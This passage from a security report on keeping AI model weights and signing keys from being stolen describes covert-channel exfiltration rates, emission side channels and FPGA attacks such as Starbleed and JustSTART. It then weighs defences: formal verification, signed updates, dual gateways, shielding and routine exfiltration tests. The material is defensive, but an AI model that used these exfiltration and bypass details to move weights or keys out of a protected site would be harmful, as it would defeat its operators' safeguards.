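With a single server, these methods are therefore far too slow to steal weights, but fast enough to steal a key. If 1,000 servers could each transmit at 1,000 bits per second without interfering with one another, stealing the weights would take about three months, or six days if the thief compressed them 16-fold. Nobody has demonstrated this, and interference would probably make it much slower. The thief would also have to keep malware running on all those servers and a receiver close to them.

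Chips can leak secrets through emissions without any malicious software, as the attack on the ProASIC3's activation key shows. Skorobogatov also says his method recovered the key protecting that chip's bitstream in 0.01 seconds with less than $100 of equipment, compared with about an hour using older methods. His page advertises the technology to possible customers, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. But other researchers had already recovered bitstream keys from Xilinx chips in 2011 by measuring the chips' power consumption.

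### Which remedies survive these cases?

Formal verification is the best defence against mistakes in the filter itself. Trying to prove that the budget always falls by the number of bytes sent would expose the flaw in the 12-bit counter, because the model checker would find a length for which this is false. El-Hadedy's proof for his gate applies to the design in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, so a design tool could still introduce an error afterwards. The attacks on chips would also break the proof's assumption that nobody can load a different bitstream.

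Engineers also have to prove the right property. According to Ender and colleagues, checking the 7-Series design against its specification would not have revealed Starbleed, because the flaw was already visible in the published documentation. The engineers would have needed to check a separate rule, such as one forbidding decrypted data from reaching a register that outsiders can read.

Signed updates help only if the component that loads the bitstream checks the signature. If Cisco had added a check to its update program, an intruder with root rights could have bypassed it by writing directly to the memory chip. The check inside the FPGA can also fail, as JustSTART shows. After Starbleed, Ender and colleagues suggested first loading a small signed bitstream that would decrypt the main one, so that owners could patch the decryption circuit. On UltraScale chips, this would have relied on the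 signature check that JustSTART later bypassed.

If updates require a quorum of approvers, the HSM that holds the signing key has to enforce it, because the FPGA checks only one signature. The approvers can't judge a bitstream by reading it, so they should compare independently built copies and review the test results before they sign.

Two independent gateways in series would stop many of the attacks in this section. An intruder who replaced the bitstream in one would still be limited by the cap in the other. The operator could also compare their meters. If one recorded eight bytes and the other 4,104, the operator would know something was wrong before the thief had taken much. The gateways should use FPGAs from different manufacturers, different design tools and parsers written by different teams. Even then, both teams could make the same mistake if they worked from the same faulty description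 of the message format. Neither gateway would stop data from leaving through a forgotten cable that bypasses both.

Shielding is the main defence against radio and power-line signals. Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding and power conditioning for SL5 buildings, and shielded racks for machines in Weight Enclaves. They separate "Red Zones", which may hold protected information, from "Black Zones", which have no network path to it. How much of the US government's building standard applies depends on whether the operator worries only about stolen weights and keys, or also about sabotage and stolen algorithms.

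A shielded rack still needs openings for power, cooling and optical fibres, and each can weaken the shielding. Metal shielding does little against heat signals, but distance works well, since BitWhisper reached only about 40 centimetres. Keeping computers with outside connections out of the room would therefore remove the likely receivers.

Regular exfiltration tests are the only remedy here that checks the whole site at once. Staff put a harmless marked file on one of the protected machines and try to get it out by every route they can think of, including private lines, management ports and maintenance laptops. They should also send messages of every permitted length, compare the meter's reading with an independent count, and cut the gateway's power to confirm that traffic stops.

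A site can pass such a test and still have another route out, and a new route can open the next day. A terabyte can leave through an unguarded line of 100 megabits per second in 22 hours, so a monthly test would probably come too late. The operator should repeat the tests after every change to the cabling or configuration, and compare the site's actual connections with an approved list every day.
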